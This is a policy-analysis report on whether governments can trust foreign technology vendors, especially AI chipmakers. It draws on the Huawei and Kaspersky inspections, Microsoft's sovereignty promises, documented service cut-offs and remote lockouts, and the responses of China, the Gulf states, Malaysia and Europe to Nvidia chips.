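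In May the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei. The NCSC expected the new rules to cut Huawei off from the chips in its existing designs, so that it would have to redesign its products around other companies' processors or build new ones with untested tools. The agency doubted that it could vouch for the results, partly because it had little confidence in a hurried redesign given Huawei's engineering record.

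The sanctions also disrupted the inspections. HCSEC belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on an American trade blacklist, so American export law no longer allowed Huawei to send HCSEC the affected products or their designs.

In July 2020 the UK government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and ordered them to remove all of it from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Its announcement, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020), gave US sanctions against Huawei as the reason.

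That reason explains the purchase ban better than the removal. The NCSC was still willing to oversee 5G equipment made before the sanctions, and its published analysis did not recommend removing that equipment. The NCSC had considered removing Huawei from all British networks and judged this riskier than leaving the equipment in place. The government chose a slower and narrower removal than the one the NCSC had considered. In November 2020 Huawei moved HCSEC into a separate company that was not on the blacklist, which allowed inspections to continue, but the government kept the ban.

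Politics probably explains much of the rest. *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment* (Meyer, 2020) described the ban as giving in to pressure from the United States and from many Conservative members of Parliament. Segal (2020), an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, also mentioned the pandemic and China's crackdown in Hong Kong.

When the government made the ban legally binding in October 2022, its press release, *Huawei legal notices issued*, again attributed the ban to the sanctions. But the *Designation Notice under section 105Z8 of the Communications Act 2003* first cited Chinese control of Huawei and the Chinese state's cyber-attacks, then laws that could let China have "covert and malicious functionality" put into Huawei's equipment. It listed poor engineering, the sanctions and Huawei's large market share after these.

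Huawei objected that Britain examined its products more closely than other vendors' and had no evidence that Huawei's were worse. The government rejected this in *Proposals to issue a designation notice and designated vendor direction for Huawei* (2022), arguing that Huawei's combined risks were much greater than other vendors'. But Huawei had a point about the evidence, because Britain had no similar centre for Ericsson or Nokia, so nobody could compare their published records with Huawei's. A vendor that opens its products gives critics a list of defects that they don't have for its more secretive rivals.

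The government's decisions repeatedly went against the inspection results. Britain kept Huawei after the bad reports of 2018 and 2019, then decided in 2020 to remove it because of American sanctions. It made the removal legally binding after Huawei had fixed some of the problems. The government stopped publishing the board's reports after 2021, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, so the public can no longer follow the centre's findings.

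### Kaspersky's move to Switzerland

In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's antivirus software. The department cited ties between Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, and Russian laws that could compel the company to help. American newspapers then reported that Russian hackers had used the software to find secret files on the home computer of a National Security Agency employee. Kaspersky replied that its software had collected the files during an ordinary search for malicious programs, and that it had deleted them.

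Kaspersky began its Global Transparency Initiative that October. It opened a centre in Zurich in 2018, followed by others around the world, where governments and business customers could read its source code. They could also rebuild the software and compare it with the version on sale, which Huawei's inspectors had struggled to do. By the end of 2020 Kaspersky had moved its storage and processing of customers' suspicious files to Zurich for Europe, North America and parts of Asia. One of the four largest accounting firms audited how Kaspersky developed and released its virus-detection updates.

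No reviewer publicly reported a hidden function, but in March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, advised customers to replace Kaspersky's antivirus software. Without accusing the company of wrongdoing, the BSI argued that antivirus software has deep access to a computer and needs a permanent, encrypted connection to the vendor, which the customer cannot check. It warned that a Russian company might attack its customers willingly or under compulsion, or that someone might use the company's systems to attack them without its knowledge.

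Kaspersky called the warning political and challenged it in court. The administrative court in Cologne rejected the challenge in April 2022, and a higher court upheld the warning later that month. In assessing the transparency programme, the Cologne judges could not rule out that programmers in Russia would gain access to the data in Switzerland. They also considered it practically impossible to monitor the source code and updates permanently, because there was too much complex code and it changed too often.

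The United States went further in June 2024, when the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to Americans. Kaspersky had proposed letting an independent third party verify its products. The department concluded that nothing "short of a total prohibition" would deal with the Russian government's ability to influence or direct the company. It worried that Kaspersky could collect customers' data, install malicious software or withhold updates, but it did not base the ban on proof that Kaspersky had done any of this.

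Shortly before the ban on updates took effect in September 2024, Kaspersky's software removed itself from many American customers' computers and installed UltraAV, another company's antivirus program. Kaspersky wanted to keep its customers protected and had announced a transfer by email, but some were surprised to find a program they had not chosen. Reading all of Kaspersky's source code in 2023 would not have told a customer that the company would later do this.

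### Microsoft's promises to Europe

Governments in Microsoft's Government Security Program can read the source code of Windows, and since 2015 they have been able to do so at a centre in Brussels. By 2025, however, European governments were less worried about the code than about the risk that Washington would order American companies to stop serving them, which reading the code could not rule out.

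In April 2025 Microsoft said it would add a clause to its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, promising to contest any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, in court if necessary. It would also store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if it had to suspend service. A board made up only of European nationals would oversee its European data centres. These promises seemed more urgent the following month, when news outlets reported that the International Criminal Court's prosecutor had lost access to a Microsoft email account.

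In June, French senators asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never hand over French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' agreement. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened.

His answer doesn't contradict the April commitments, because Microsoft can promise to fight an order but can't guarantee that it will win. A lawsuit would protect a customer from a sudden shutdown only if a court suspended the order while it heard the case. As far as the public knows, the US government has not ordered Microsoft to suspend a European government's services, so the promise is untested.

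Microsoft also began to offer customers more control. In June 2025 it announced options that let customers hold their own encryption keys, require staff based in Europe to approve remote access, and run Microsoft's software in their own data centres. In February 2026 it expanded the software that can run with no connection to its cloud, including large AI models. Customer-held keys protect data better than a vendor's promise to resist government demands. In January 2026 Forbes reported that Microsoft had given the FBI keys to unlock three encrypted laptops in a fraud case, which it could do because it held copies of the keys.

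For its most sensitive government data, France favours cloud providers that are protected from non-European laws. One such provider is Bleu, which uses Microsoft's technology but is owned and run by the French companies Orange and Capgemini. In January 2026 the French government said its departments would replace Microsoft Teams and Zoom with a French video-calling service by 2027. But most European governments remain Microsoft customers, partly because replacing its software would be slow and expensive.

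### What the inspections changed

| | Huawei in Britain | Kaspersky | Microsoft in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the vendor offered | Source code, equipment and a laboratory | Source code, outside audits and data storage in Switzerland | Source code, a promise to contest orders, backup code in Switzerland and more customer control |
| Who inspected | British staff with security clearance | Governments, business customers and private auditors | Governments in its source-code programme |
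| What they reported publicly | Hundreds of flaws, but no evidence of state interference | No hidden function | No hidden function |
| What governments did | Limited its role, then banned new 5G equipment and ordered its removal | Germany warned against it, and the United States banned it | Most stayed, while some moved sensitive work elsewhere |
| Did the findings decide it? | No, though they counted against Huawei | No | No |

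These cases support the view that an audit can reveal poor quality but cannot settle distrust of a vendor's home state. Only Huawei's inspections clearly support the point about quality, since the other two vendors' reviewers published no comparable list of defects. All three cases support the point about distrust. The German and American authorities objected to what Russia could make Kaspersky do next, and Carniaux's testimony raised the same worry about the United States.

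Inspection was still useful. HCSEC helped keep the British market open to Huawei for about ten years, while the United States largely excluded the company. The inspectors also learned enough about the equipment's defects that the HCSEC Oversight Board expected the NCSC to be able to direct repairs in an emergency. When the sanctions made new equipment hard to inspect, the NCSC stopped supporting its use. Britain would buy Huawei's equipment only if it could inspect it, but it never considered the ability to inspect a sufficient reason to trust the company.

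Three famous cases are also a biased sample, because inspections that satisfy a government rarely make the news. Two counterexamples come from China, which has at least as much reason as Britain to distrust foreign technology.

Microsoft gave Chinese officials access to the Windows source code in 2003. China excluded Windows 8 from government purchases in 2014, but in 2017 Microsoft and a state-owned Chinese company offered an edition of Windows 10 for government use. This edition let agencies manage its telemetry and updates and use their own encryption. Inspection and local control kept Microsoft in the market, but China has since pushed its agencies towards Chinese operating systems.

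Tesla is the other counterexample. Some Chinese government and military sites had barred its cars for fear that their cameras would send pictures abroad. Tesla began storing its Chinese data in China in 2021. In April 2024 a Chinese industry association and a state cybersecurity body listed its Shanghai-built models as complying with data-security rules, and Tesla said local authorities had lifted their restrictions. The list appeared while Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was visiting Beijing, so political goodwill may have mattered as much as the compliance test.

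In both cases China received some control over data or updates as well as a chance to inspect. Tesla's Shanghai factory was also a kind of hostage in Williamson's sense, because China could seize or close it to punish a breach. Kaspersky moved its customers' data to a neutral country but kept control of the updates.

### How AI chips differ

Some objections to Kaspersky apply less strongly to AI chips. Antivirus software needs new information about threats every day, whereas a chip's owner can keep the same firmware for months and study an update before installing it. The owner can also put a gateway between the chips and the outside world, or disconnect them if they don't need licence renewals. A permanent encrypted connection to the vendor was central to the German warning, and an AI chip without a licence system doesn't need one.

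A chip buyer would also have fewer products to inspect. HCSEC aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years, which at 39 evaluations a year suggests nearly 80 products. A government with three or four models of AI chip could spend much more time on each. However, HCSEC's published findings were mostly about software. Inspectors of AI chips would also have to look for hidden functions in the silicon, and the published methods for doing that are much weaker.

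Buyers of AI chips have fewer alternatives than British mobile operators, which could turn to Ericsson or Nokia. Fibre broadband is a closer comparison. The NCSC found that excluding Huawei would leave only one established supplier of fibre equipment, and it continued to support new purchases from Huawei for a transitional period despite its doubts. A government that relies on Nvidia may likewise keep buying even if an inspection raises concerns.

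Britain's policy of January 2020 offers a distrustful government a more practical model than a full ban. The government could keep American chips out of its most sensitive work and limit them to a share of its total computing power, so that some of its data centres would keep running after a shutdown. This would cost more, because software written for one company's chips often needs changes to run well on another's. But it would reduce the harm from a broken promise, and the buyer would not have to judge whether the promise was sincere.

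A backup like Microsoft's in Switzerland would not be enough for chips. Programmers can run a copy of Microsoft's cloud software on any suitable server, but a governed chip rejects firmware without a valid signature. If the vendor withdrew, an escrow agent with only the source code could not repair or replace the firmware. The agent would also need a signing key, or the chip would need a way to accept a new key from its owner.

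The United States could also stop an inspection before it started, because advanced chip designs are subject to US export controls and Nvidia might need a licence to show them to foreign inspectors. Sanctions on Huawei interrupted the work of a centre that had been running for almost a decade, and the NCSC had to help rescue it. After he left the agency, Martin told members of Parliament that Britain had to be "mindful" of American power over the technology available to other countries, according to LBC's *Change of US president will not see Huawei ban reversed* (2020). A buyer that wants to inspect American chips should therefore ask for the export licence before it pays, and for copies of the design files that stay in its own laboratory if the licence later lapses.

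## Cases in which suppliers cut off products already sold

Suppliers have cut customers off from products they had paid for, sometimes on a government's orders and sometimes on their own reading of the law. In most of the well-documented cases, the supplier closed an account or withdrew a service. Cases of a supplier disabling a machine are rarer, and nobody has publicly documented one involving an AI chip.

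### The prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes, relies heavily on American software. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against the court's staff, starting with the prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May an Associated Press article, copied by a reader to the mailing list Nexa (2025), quoted court staff as saying that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

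Microsoft's explanation has shifted. Its president, Brad Smith, denied that it had stopped or suspended services to the court, according to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*, but his denial concerned the court as a whole, not Khan's account. In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft acknowledged "the disconnection of its sanctioned official" without naming who had disconnected him. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British members of Parliament that the disconnection was "the ICC's decision", according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Microsoft later apologised for an inaccuracy in its evidence and asked Parliament to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

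It is still unclear whether Microsoft or the court closed the account, but all sides agree that the sanctions led to it. If Microsoft did, a vendor cut off a customer's senior official. If the court did, the sanctions made a customer disable part of its own system, which should worry a buyer at least as much.

In 2026 the United States extended its sanctions from individuals to the International Criminal Court itself. After the Treasury sanctioned several people in August, OFAC, the office that runs American sanctions, gave anyone dealing with them 30 days to end those dealings (*General License No. 12*, 2026). On 9 October the government sanctioned the whole court and gave American companies six months to stop doing business with it (Quell, 2026, *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*).

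The Treasury made an exception the same day to what looked like the start of a very large cut-off, issuing a licence with no end date that lets American IT companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant found the licence, according to *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The State Department told the newspaper that sanctions often include exemptions where these suit American economic and security interests. Washington therefore gives some weight to its vendors' sales, but it can withdraw the licence at any time.

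By then the court had stopped using Microsoft's software anyway, and accounts of who ended the relationship also conflict. Azernews' *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* (2026) relays a defence lawyer's claim that Microsoft ended it. Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026) reports that the court ended it to prepare for sanctions. The Nieuws.nl account is more likely, because the German newspaper Handelsblatt had reported in October 2025 that the court planned to switch to openDesk, a German open-source office suite.

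The court still depended on American companies after leaving one vendor. A court official estimated that more than 90% of the court's work relied directly or indirectly on American companies in early 2025, according to the Asser Institute's *[Explainer] US sanctions against the ICC* (2026). The institute's sanctions expert, James Patrick Sexton, expects the sanctions to deter European suppliers as well.

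### An Indian oil refiner

Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner on 18 July 2025. Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. Its employees lost email and the Teams chat and meeting service. According to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), Nayara complained that it had also lost access to its own data and tools despite "fully paid-up licences".

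Microsoft's suspension of services to Nayara Energy lasted about two days, from Monday 28 July until ten o'clock on Wednesday morning, according to Rediff (2025). Nayara had sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services just before the hearing. Nayara described the outcome as a ruling in its favour, but it withdrew its petition once the services were back (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*). The court therefore never decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend them.

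Nayara blamed the suspension on Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, and no official is known to have ordered it. Microsoft restored service quickly, which suggests that it had some choice. The lawsuit may have prompted the reversal, but Microsoft was also talking to European officials, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*.

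The damage from Microsoft's suspension of services to Nayara Energy is hard to separate from the sanctions' other effects. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reports that Nayara cut refining because it lacked storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts, not because it had lost its email.

Surprisingly for chip buyers, European law led Microsoft, an American vendor, to cut off Nayara, an Indian customer. A buyer that worries only about the issuing state may overlook the laws of other places where its vendor does business. Nayara also had an advantage that many buyers lack, because it could sue Microsoft's Indian subsidiary in a local court and no American order prevented Microsoft from restoring the service.

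### Satellite pictures for Ukraine

The American company Maxar supplies satellite images to Ukraine through Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery, a US government portal. Ukrainian users lost access to the portal on 6 March 2025. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs it, told ABC News that it had suspended their access under the administration's directive on support to Ukraine (Seyler, 2025).

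Some early reports blamed Maxar, but the company said the US government had made the decision (Arab News). Users received a notice that their accounts were blocked "due to an administrative request" (Euromaidan Press, *Maxar confirms US government blocked Ukrainian access to satellite data*, 2025). Access was back by 12 March (Haftko, *Maxar restores access to commercial satellite imagery for Ukraine*, 2025), a day after Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal.

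This was not quite a case of cutting off a product already sold, because the US government had bought the images and was sharing them. It is still the clearest example of a government using a cut-off to win a concession, and the US used it against a country it had been helping to fight a war.

### AI services for the Israeli military

One documented cut-off included AI. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review and in September disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. It acted under its own terms of service, which ban mass surveillance of civilians, and no government ordered it to.

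Microsoft said it reviewed its own business records, such as financial statements and internal messages, and did not look at the ministry's content. A vendor can therefore learn enough to cut a customer off without reading the customer's data, and limiting what the chips disclosed would not have prevented this cutoff. The Guardian later reported that the unit had moved its data out within days of the first article, so the cutoff may have had little effect.

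Many people would approve of Microsoft's decision, but defence ministries in other countries will notice that a private company judged a foreign military's conduct and withdrew a service that military was using.

### Tractors and trains

In 2022 Russian troops took 27 pieces of John Deere farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. In May of that year CNN reported, citing an unnamed Ukrainian contact, that the thieves had shipped some of it to Chechnya, more than 1,000 km away, but could not start it because someone had locked it remotely. The contact thought the thieves were looking for a way around the lock. It is unclear who locked the machines and whether they ever worked again.

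This is the closest of these cases to a kill switch on a governed chip. The lock was used against thieves, presumably with the dealer's approval, much as supporters of governed chips hope to disable smuggled ones. But it worked regardless of who had the machine, so whoever sent the command could presumably have locked out a paying farmer too.

In 2022, several trains made by the Polish company Newag would not start after an independent workshop had serviced them. The workshop hired three security researchers from the group Dragon Sector, who studied the software for weeks and found a way to unlock the trains. They reported finding code that disabled a train if it stood for several days at the coordinates of a competitor's workshop. Newag denied writing such code and sued the researchers.

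If the researchers are right, the trains contained a hidden function that needed no command or connection, so a gateway would not have stopped it. The case gives inspectors some hope, because three people found the function without the manufacturer's help. But they began looking only after the trains had stopped, and they had to search only software, not chip hardware.

### The F-35

Buyers of the F-35, an American fighter jet that about twenty countries fly or have ordered, worry about a kill switch more often than buyers of any other product. The fear spread in March 2025, after the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine. The Pentagon office in charge of the F-35 replied that the jet has no kill switch. Officials in Belgium and Switzerland, which had ordered F-35s, also dismissed the idea that Washington could control the jets remotely. Those officials had an interest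 in defending the purchase, and nobody has published an independent inspection, but nobody has produced evidence of a switch either.

Even if the denial is accurate, the aircraft depends on American support in other ways. Its operators draw spare parts from a shared pool, and the Pentagon owns each part until a mechanic fits it. The aircraft also needs mission data files, which describe enemy radars and missiles so that it can recognise them. Laboratories at an American air base in Florida prepare these files for most partners, though some partners have their own staff there. Israel has negotiated more independence and can add its own systems.

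An F-35 without this support could still take off, but it would become less useful and eventually stop flying. Iran's American F-14 fighters suggest that this might take a long time. Iran received 79 of them before the 1979 revolution, after which the United States cut off parts and support. Iran kept some flying for decades with smuggled and home-made parts, though many were out of action at any one time.

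The documented F-35 cut-off happened before delivery was complete. Turkey took formal ownership of its first jets in 2018, but they stayed in the United States for pilot training. In 2019, after Turkey had paid about $1.4 billion, the United States expelled it from the programme for buying a Russian air-defence system and kept the jets.

### Comparing the means

| What happened | Case | Who decided | How long it lasted | Main dispute |
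|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service withdrawn | ICC prosecutor's email, 2025 | Microsoft or the court, after US sanctions | No return announced | Who closed the account |
| Service withdrawn | Nayara Energy, 2025 | Microsoft, after EU sanctions | About two days | Whether the sanctions required it |
| Service withdrawn | Satellite images for Ukraine, 2025 | US government | About six days | Early reports blamed Maxar |
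| Service withdrawn | Israeli defence ministry, 2025 | Microsoft | No return announced | How much the unit lost |
| Machine stopped | Tractors from Melitopol, 2022 | Unclear | Unknown | Who sent the command |
| Machine stopped | Polish trains, 2022 | Newag, according to the researchers | Until the researchers unlocked them | Who wrote the code |
| Delivery stopped | Turkey's F-35s, 2019 | US government | Years | Whether the expulsion was justified |

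Four of the seven cases involve withdrawn service, making it the most common here of the four ways to lose a chip. Two involve a function in the machine itself, one involves supply, and none involves an expiring licence.

Suppliers and governments have good reasons to prefer withdrawing a service over disabling a device remotely. Withdrawal needs no special engineering, sanctions law already forbids companies to serve certain customers, and the supplier can easily reverse it. But the comparison also partly reflects the products involved. Email and satellite images reach customers as online services, so nobody could have cut them off by sending a command to a device. Three of the four service cases also involve a single company.

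These seven cases were chosen for their prominence, so they can't show how often suppliers cut customers off. Journalists report on a refinery that loses its email, but not on the millions of customers whose software works as usual. Cases in which a supplier quietly delays an update or slightly slows a machine may also go unreported. Without the number of sales and the number of quiet cut-offs, we can't calculate a rate, and the list is little help in estimating the risk to any particular chip buyer.

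These cases show which events a promise of "no kill switch" does not cover. In five of the seven, the supplier could have made and kept that promise and still cut off the product.

The gap is widest for AI chips when the buyer rents them. A ministry that uses a neocloud's chips could lose access as quickly as Nayara lost its email, because the neocloud only has to close an account. The chips would still work for other customers, so Nvidia's denial would remain true. A ministry that rents should therefore care less about the chip than about its contract with the neocloud, including how much notice it would get and whether it could retrieve its data.

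A ministry that owns its chips is more like an F-35 operator, because chips that need no licence renewals would keep running for a time without the vendor's support. Before making the final payment, the ministry can test how much its chips depend on the vendor by running them with every outside connection closed. The test would have to last longer than any built-in licence, since a chip with a three-month licence would pass a one-month test.

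## How governments buying AI chips have responded

Governments seldom publish tests of how long their chips run without the vendor, so the best public evidence of what they believe is what they say about American chips and whether they keep buying them. Chinese officials have accused Nvidia of selling chips that can be switched off from abroad, yet Chinese companies have ordered as many Nvidia chips as they can get.

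### The accusation against the H20

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker AI chip, to comply with American limits on sales to China. Washington blocked those sales in April 2025 and agreed in July to let them resume. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and demanded that it explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and submit relevant materials (Fortune, 2025). The regulator said in a statement quoted by TRT World that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips contained mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown.

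The regulator did not name the experts, and CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* found no public evidence for the claim. The claim may have come from the American debate over chip smuggling. In May 2025, Representative Bill Foster had told Reuters that much of the technology needed to track chips was already in Nvidia's products. If so, the regulator was repeating American statements about what the chips could do rather than reporting the results of an inspection.

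The summons had little legal force. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty. Nvidia denied the allegation the same day. A commentary in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, then called on the company to supply "convincing security proofs", but did not say what would count as proof.

Chinese laboratories could have looked for proof of a hidden function themselves, because Nvidia had been selling the H20 in China for more than a year. Publishing such a discovery would have badly damaged Nvidia and helped Huawei, so the silence suggests that inspectors had found nothing they could demonstrate, although a government might also keep quiet to protect its methods. This is only modest evidence that the H20 had no hidden function, because the published methods for inspecting modern chips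 are poor.

### From warnings to import licences

Over the following months Beijing made American chips harder to buy. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres could use only Chinese AI chips, and that centres less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips.

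President Trump then approved sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, in December 2025. The American rules required an outside laboratory in the United States to test the chips before export, which is unlikely to have reassured anyone in Beijing who feared tampering. In January 2026, Reuters reported that China had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, three of its largest internet companies. But Nvidia's finance chief said in May that the company had not yet earned any revenue from the H200 in China, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

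In July, Chinese officials told several companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200 chips, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. The first chips arrived in August. ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000, according to a Financial Times report cited by Moon (2026) in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*. The combined 20,000 was about 5% of the number reported in January. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, China was by then licensing imports case by case. American licenses apparently allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland, James reported.

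### Demand that outlasted the warnings

Chinese buyers have not behaved as if they expected their chips to stop working. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and company disclosures and found Chinese computing projects worth over $3 billion that were designed around restricted Nvidia chips. The buyers included universities and ventures backed by local governments, according to the Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne as *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026). The total exceeds spending on chips because it also covers buildings, power systems and plans that may never go ahead.

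Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, but he was talking about what Nvidia could sell directly. Chips also reach China through resellers and smugglers, and the research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia still accounted for 34% of the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026.

In October 2026 Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had outstanding orders, worth over $35 billion at list price, for more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, a newer Nvidia chip, according to *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says* (2026). Nvidia warned that it might not be able to fill the orders, and customers who expect a shortage often order more than they need.

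AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought a small number of H200s in October. This is more surprising than the larger purchases, because if American officials ever disabled chips in China, this university's would presumably be among the first. Its staff may consider a shutdown unlikely, or may plan to run the chips offline.

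### Fear of remote control or protection of Chinese chipmakers

Beijing may have imposed its restrictions because it fears that the United States could control the chips, or because it wants to reserve the market for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. The Straits Times mentions both motives. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) attributes the limits on H200 purchases to China's drive for self-sufficiency.

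| What happened | Does fear of remote control explain it? | Does protecting Chinese chipmakers explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators accused the H20 but published no evidence | Possibly, if they kept their findings secret | Yes |
| State-funded data centres had to use Chinese chips | Yes | Yes |
| Companies had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do | No | Yes |
| Approvals came when computing power was short | Only if the fear was mild | Yes |
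| Most licensed H200s had to stay abroad | It limits spying on mainland networks but not shutdowns | Yes |
| Sensitive agencies could not buy H200s | Yes | Partly |

The last row comes from a Bloomberg report of January 2026 that Beijing would keep H200s out of the military, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies. This is the best evidence that Beijing's security fears are real. If it cared only about its chipmakers, it would have had little reason to treat a power-grid operator differently from a video app.

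Protecting Chinese chipmakers explains the rest of China's response better than fear of a remote shutdown does. Buyers had to show, roughly, that Huawei's chips were too slow for their work, which does not make a remote shutdown any less dangerous. Feng quotes analysts who saw the July decision as a way to "temporarily ease" a shortage while Chinese chipmakers caught up.

The accusation may also have been useful in trade talks, which were under way when the regulator summoned Nvidia. Beijing could have had all three motives. But if protecting its chipmakers is the main reason for the limits on private companies, better assurances from Nvidia would not remove those limits, because China would still want its own chip industry even after a perfect audit of the H200.

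### The terms Gulf states accepted

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have much smaller chip industries to protect than China does, and they have accepted strict American conditions. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems. The two companies also signed a binding security assurance agreement that they had developed with the US and Emirati governments. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

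Those conditions protect the United States from the buyer and are meant to keep chips and computing power away from China. The published parts contain no American promise in return never to disable the chips.

Giving up Huawei may be a bigger concession for the Gulf states than the reporting requirements, because a company that has removed its Chinese equipment and trained its staff on American systems can't easily threaten to switch suppliers if the vendor breaks a promise. Gulf governments presumably know this but still want the chips.

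### Malaysia's missing list

Malaysia tried to keep open the option of using Chinese AI chips. In May 2025, a deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips, but withdrew the statement a day later. That July, under American pressure, Malaysia began requiring permits for exporting American AI chips.

The pressure increased in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud providers in the region already had to join Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reported that Nvidia also wanted foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. One response, "It will definitely hurt business", was a complaint about losing Chinese customers, not about surveillance.

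On 12 November Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he had no plans to investigate a local unit of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under American suspicion. The same day he described a possible law that would require anyone planning a data centre to disclose its operator, location and number of GPUs, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Within a week Malaysia was investigating the Megaspeed unit and telling data centres to follow the new American rules. Johari still said that he had seen no evidence of illegal re-exports and that "we cannot simply accuse", according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

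By 1 December the Malaysian government had ordered the operators of all 117 approved data-centre projects to stop dealing with seven blacklisted firms. Johari told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the rules because it did not know who was importing the chips. He asked Washington for a list of importers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

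Malaysia's public objection is that the United States knows more than Malaysia does about chips on Malaysian soil. A location system that sent each result to both governments might resolve this, and Washington would give up little by adopting it. Hiding the data from the American authorities would not resolve it. Neoclouds and their customers might like the shared system less, because they would then have two governments to worry about.

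The only conditions Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim rejected that day were ones that would keep China or other countries from investing in Malaysia. He was responding to American rules, not to Nvidia's announcement about Fleet Intelligence a day earlier. The clearest reaction to that announcement is still the qualified acceptance from Rudometkin, the sales executive with customers in Malaysia. Martin notes that the new American rules require licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Companies in these countries have the most to gain from looking cooperative, so their acceptance is poor evidence of trust.

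### Europe and India

European officials worry more openly about American cloud services than about the chips inside them. In a January 2026 resolution, the European Parliament stated that the EU relies on foreign countries for more than 80% of its digital products, services and infrastructure. In a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, 61% of technology chiefs in Western Europe expected geopolitics to make them rely more on local cloud providers. Neither figure measures fear that chips could be disabled remotely.

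One European procurement rule does cover hardware. In October 2025 the European Commission published a scoring system for a cloud contract worth up to €180 million. A fifth of the score depends on the supply chain, including where the hardware and its firmware come from. The top level permits no critical dependence on suppliers outside the EU, so a provider using Nvidia chips could hardly qualify for it.

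Europe still buys those chips. Jupiter, Europe's fastest supercomputer, opened in Germany in September 2025 and uses about 24,000 of them. Mistral, a French AI company that presents itself as a European alternative to American ones, chose Nvidia for its own data centre. "Sovereign" computing in Europe usually means that a European company owns the building and runs the service. This protects a ministry from having its account closed by an American cloud company, but not from firmware signed by an American chipmaker. Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026) reported that, with the November requirement, control of Nvidia's GPUs would no longer stop at the border.

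Since April 2025, India has required makers of internet-connected security cameras to submit their hardware, software and source code to government laboratories before selling there, mainly because officials feared Chinese spying. Manufacturers complained of delays, but India could insist because it had many other companies to buy cameras from.

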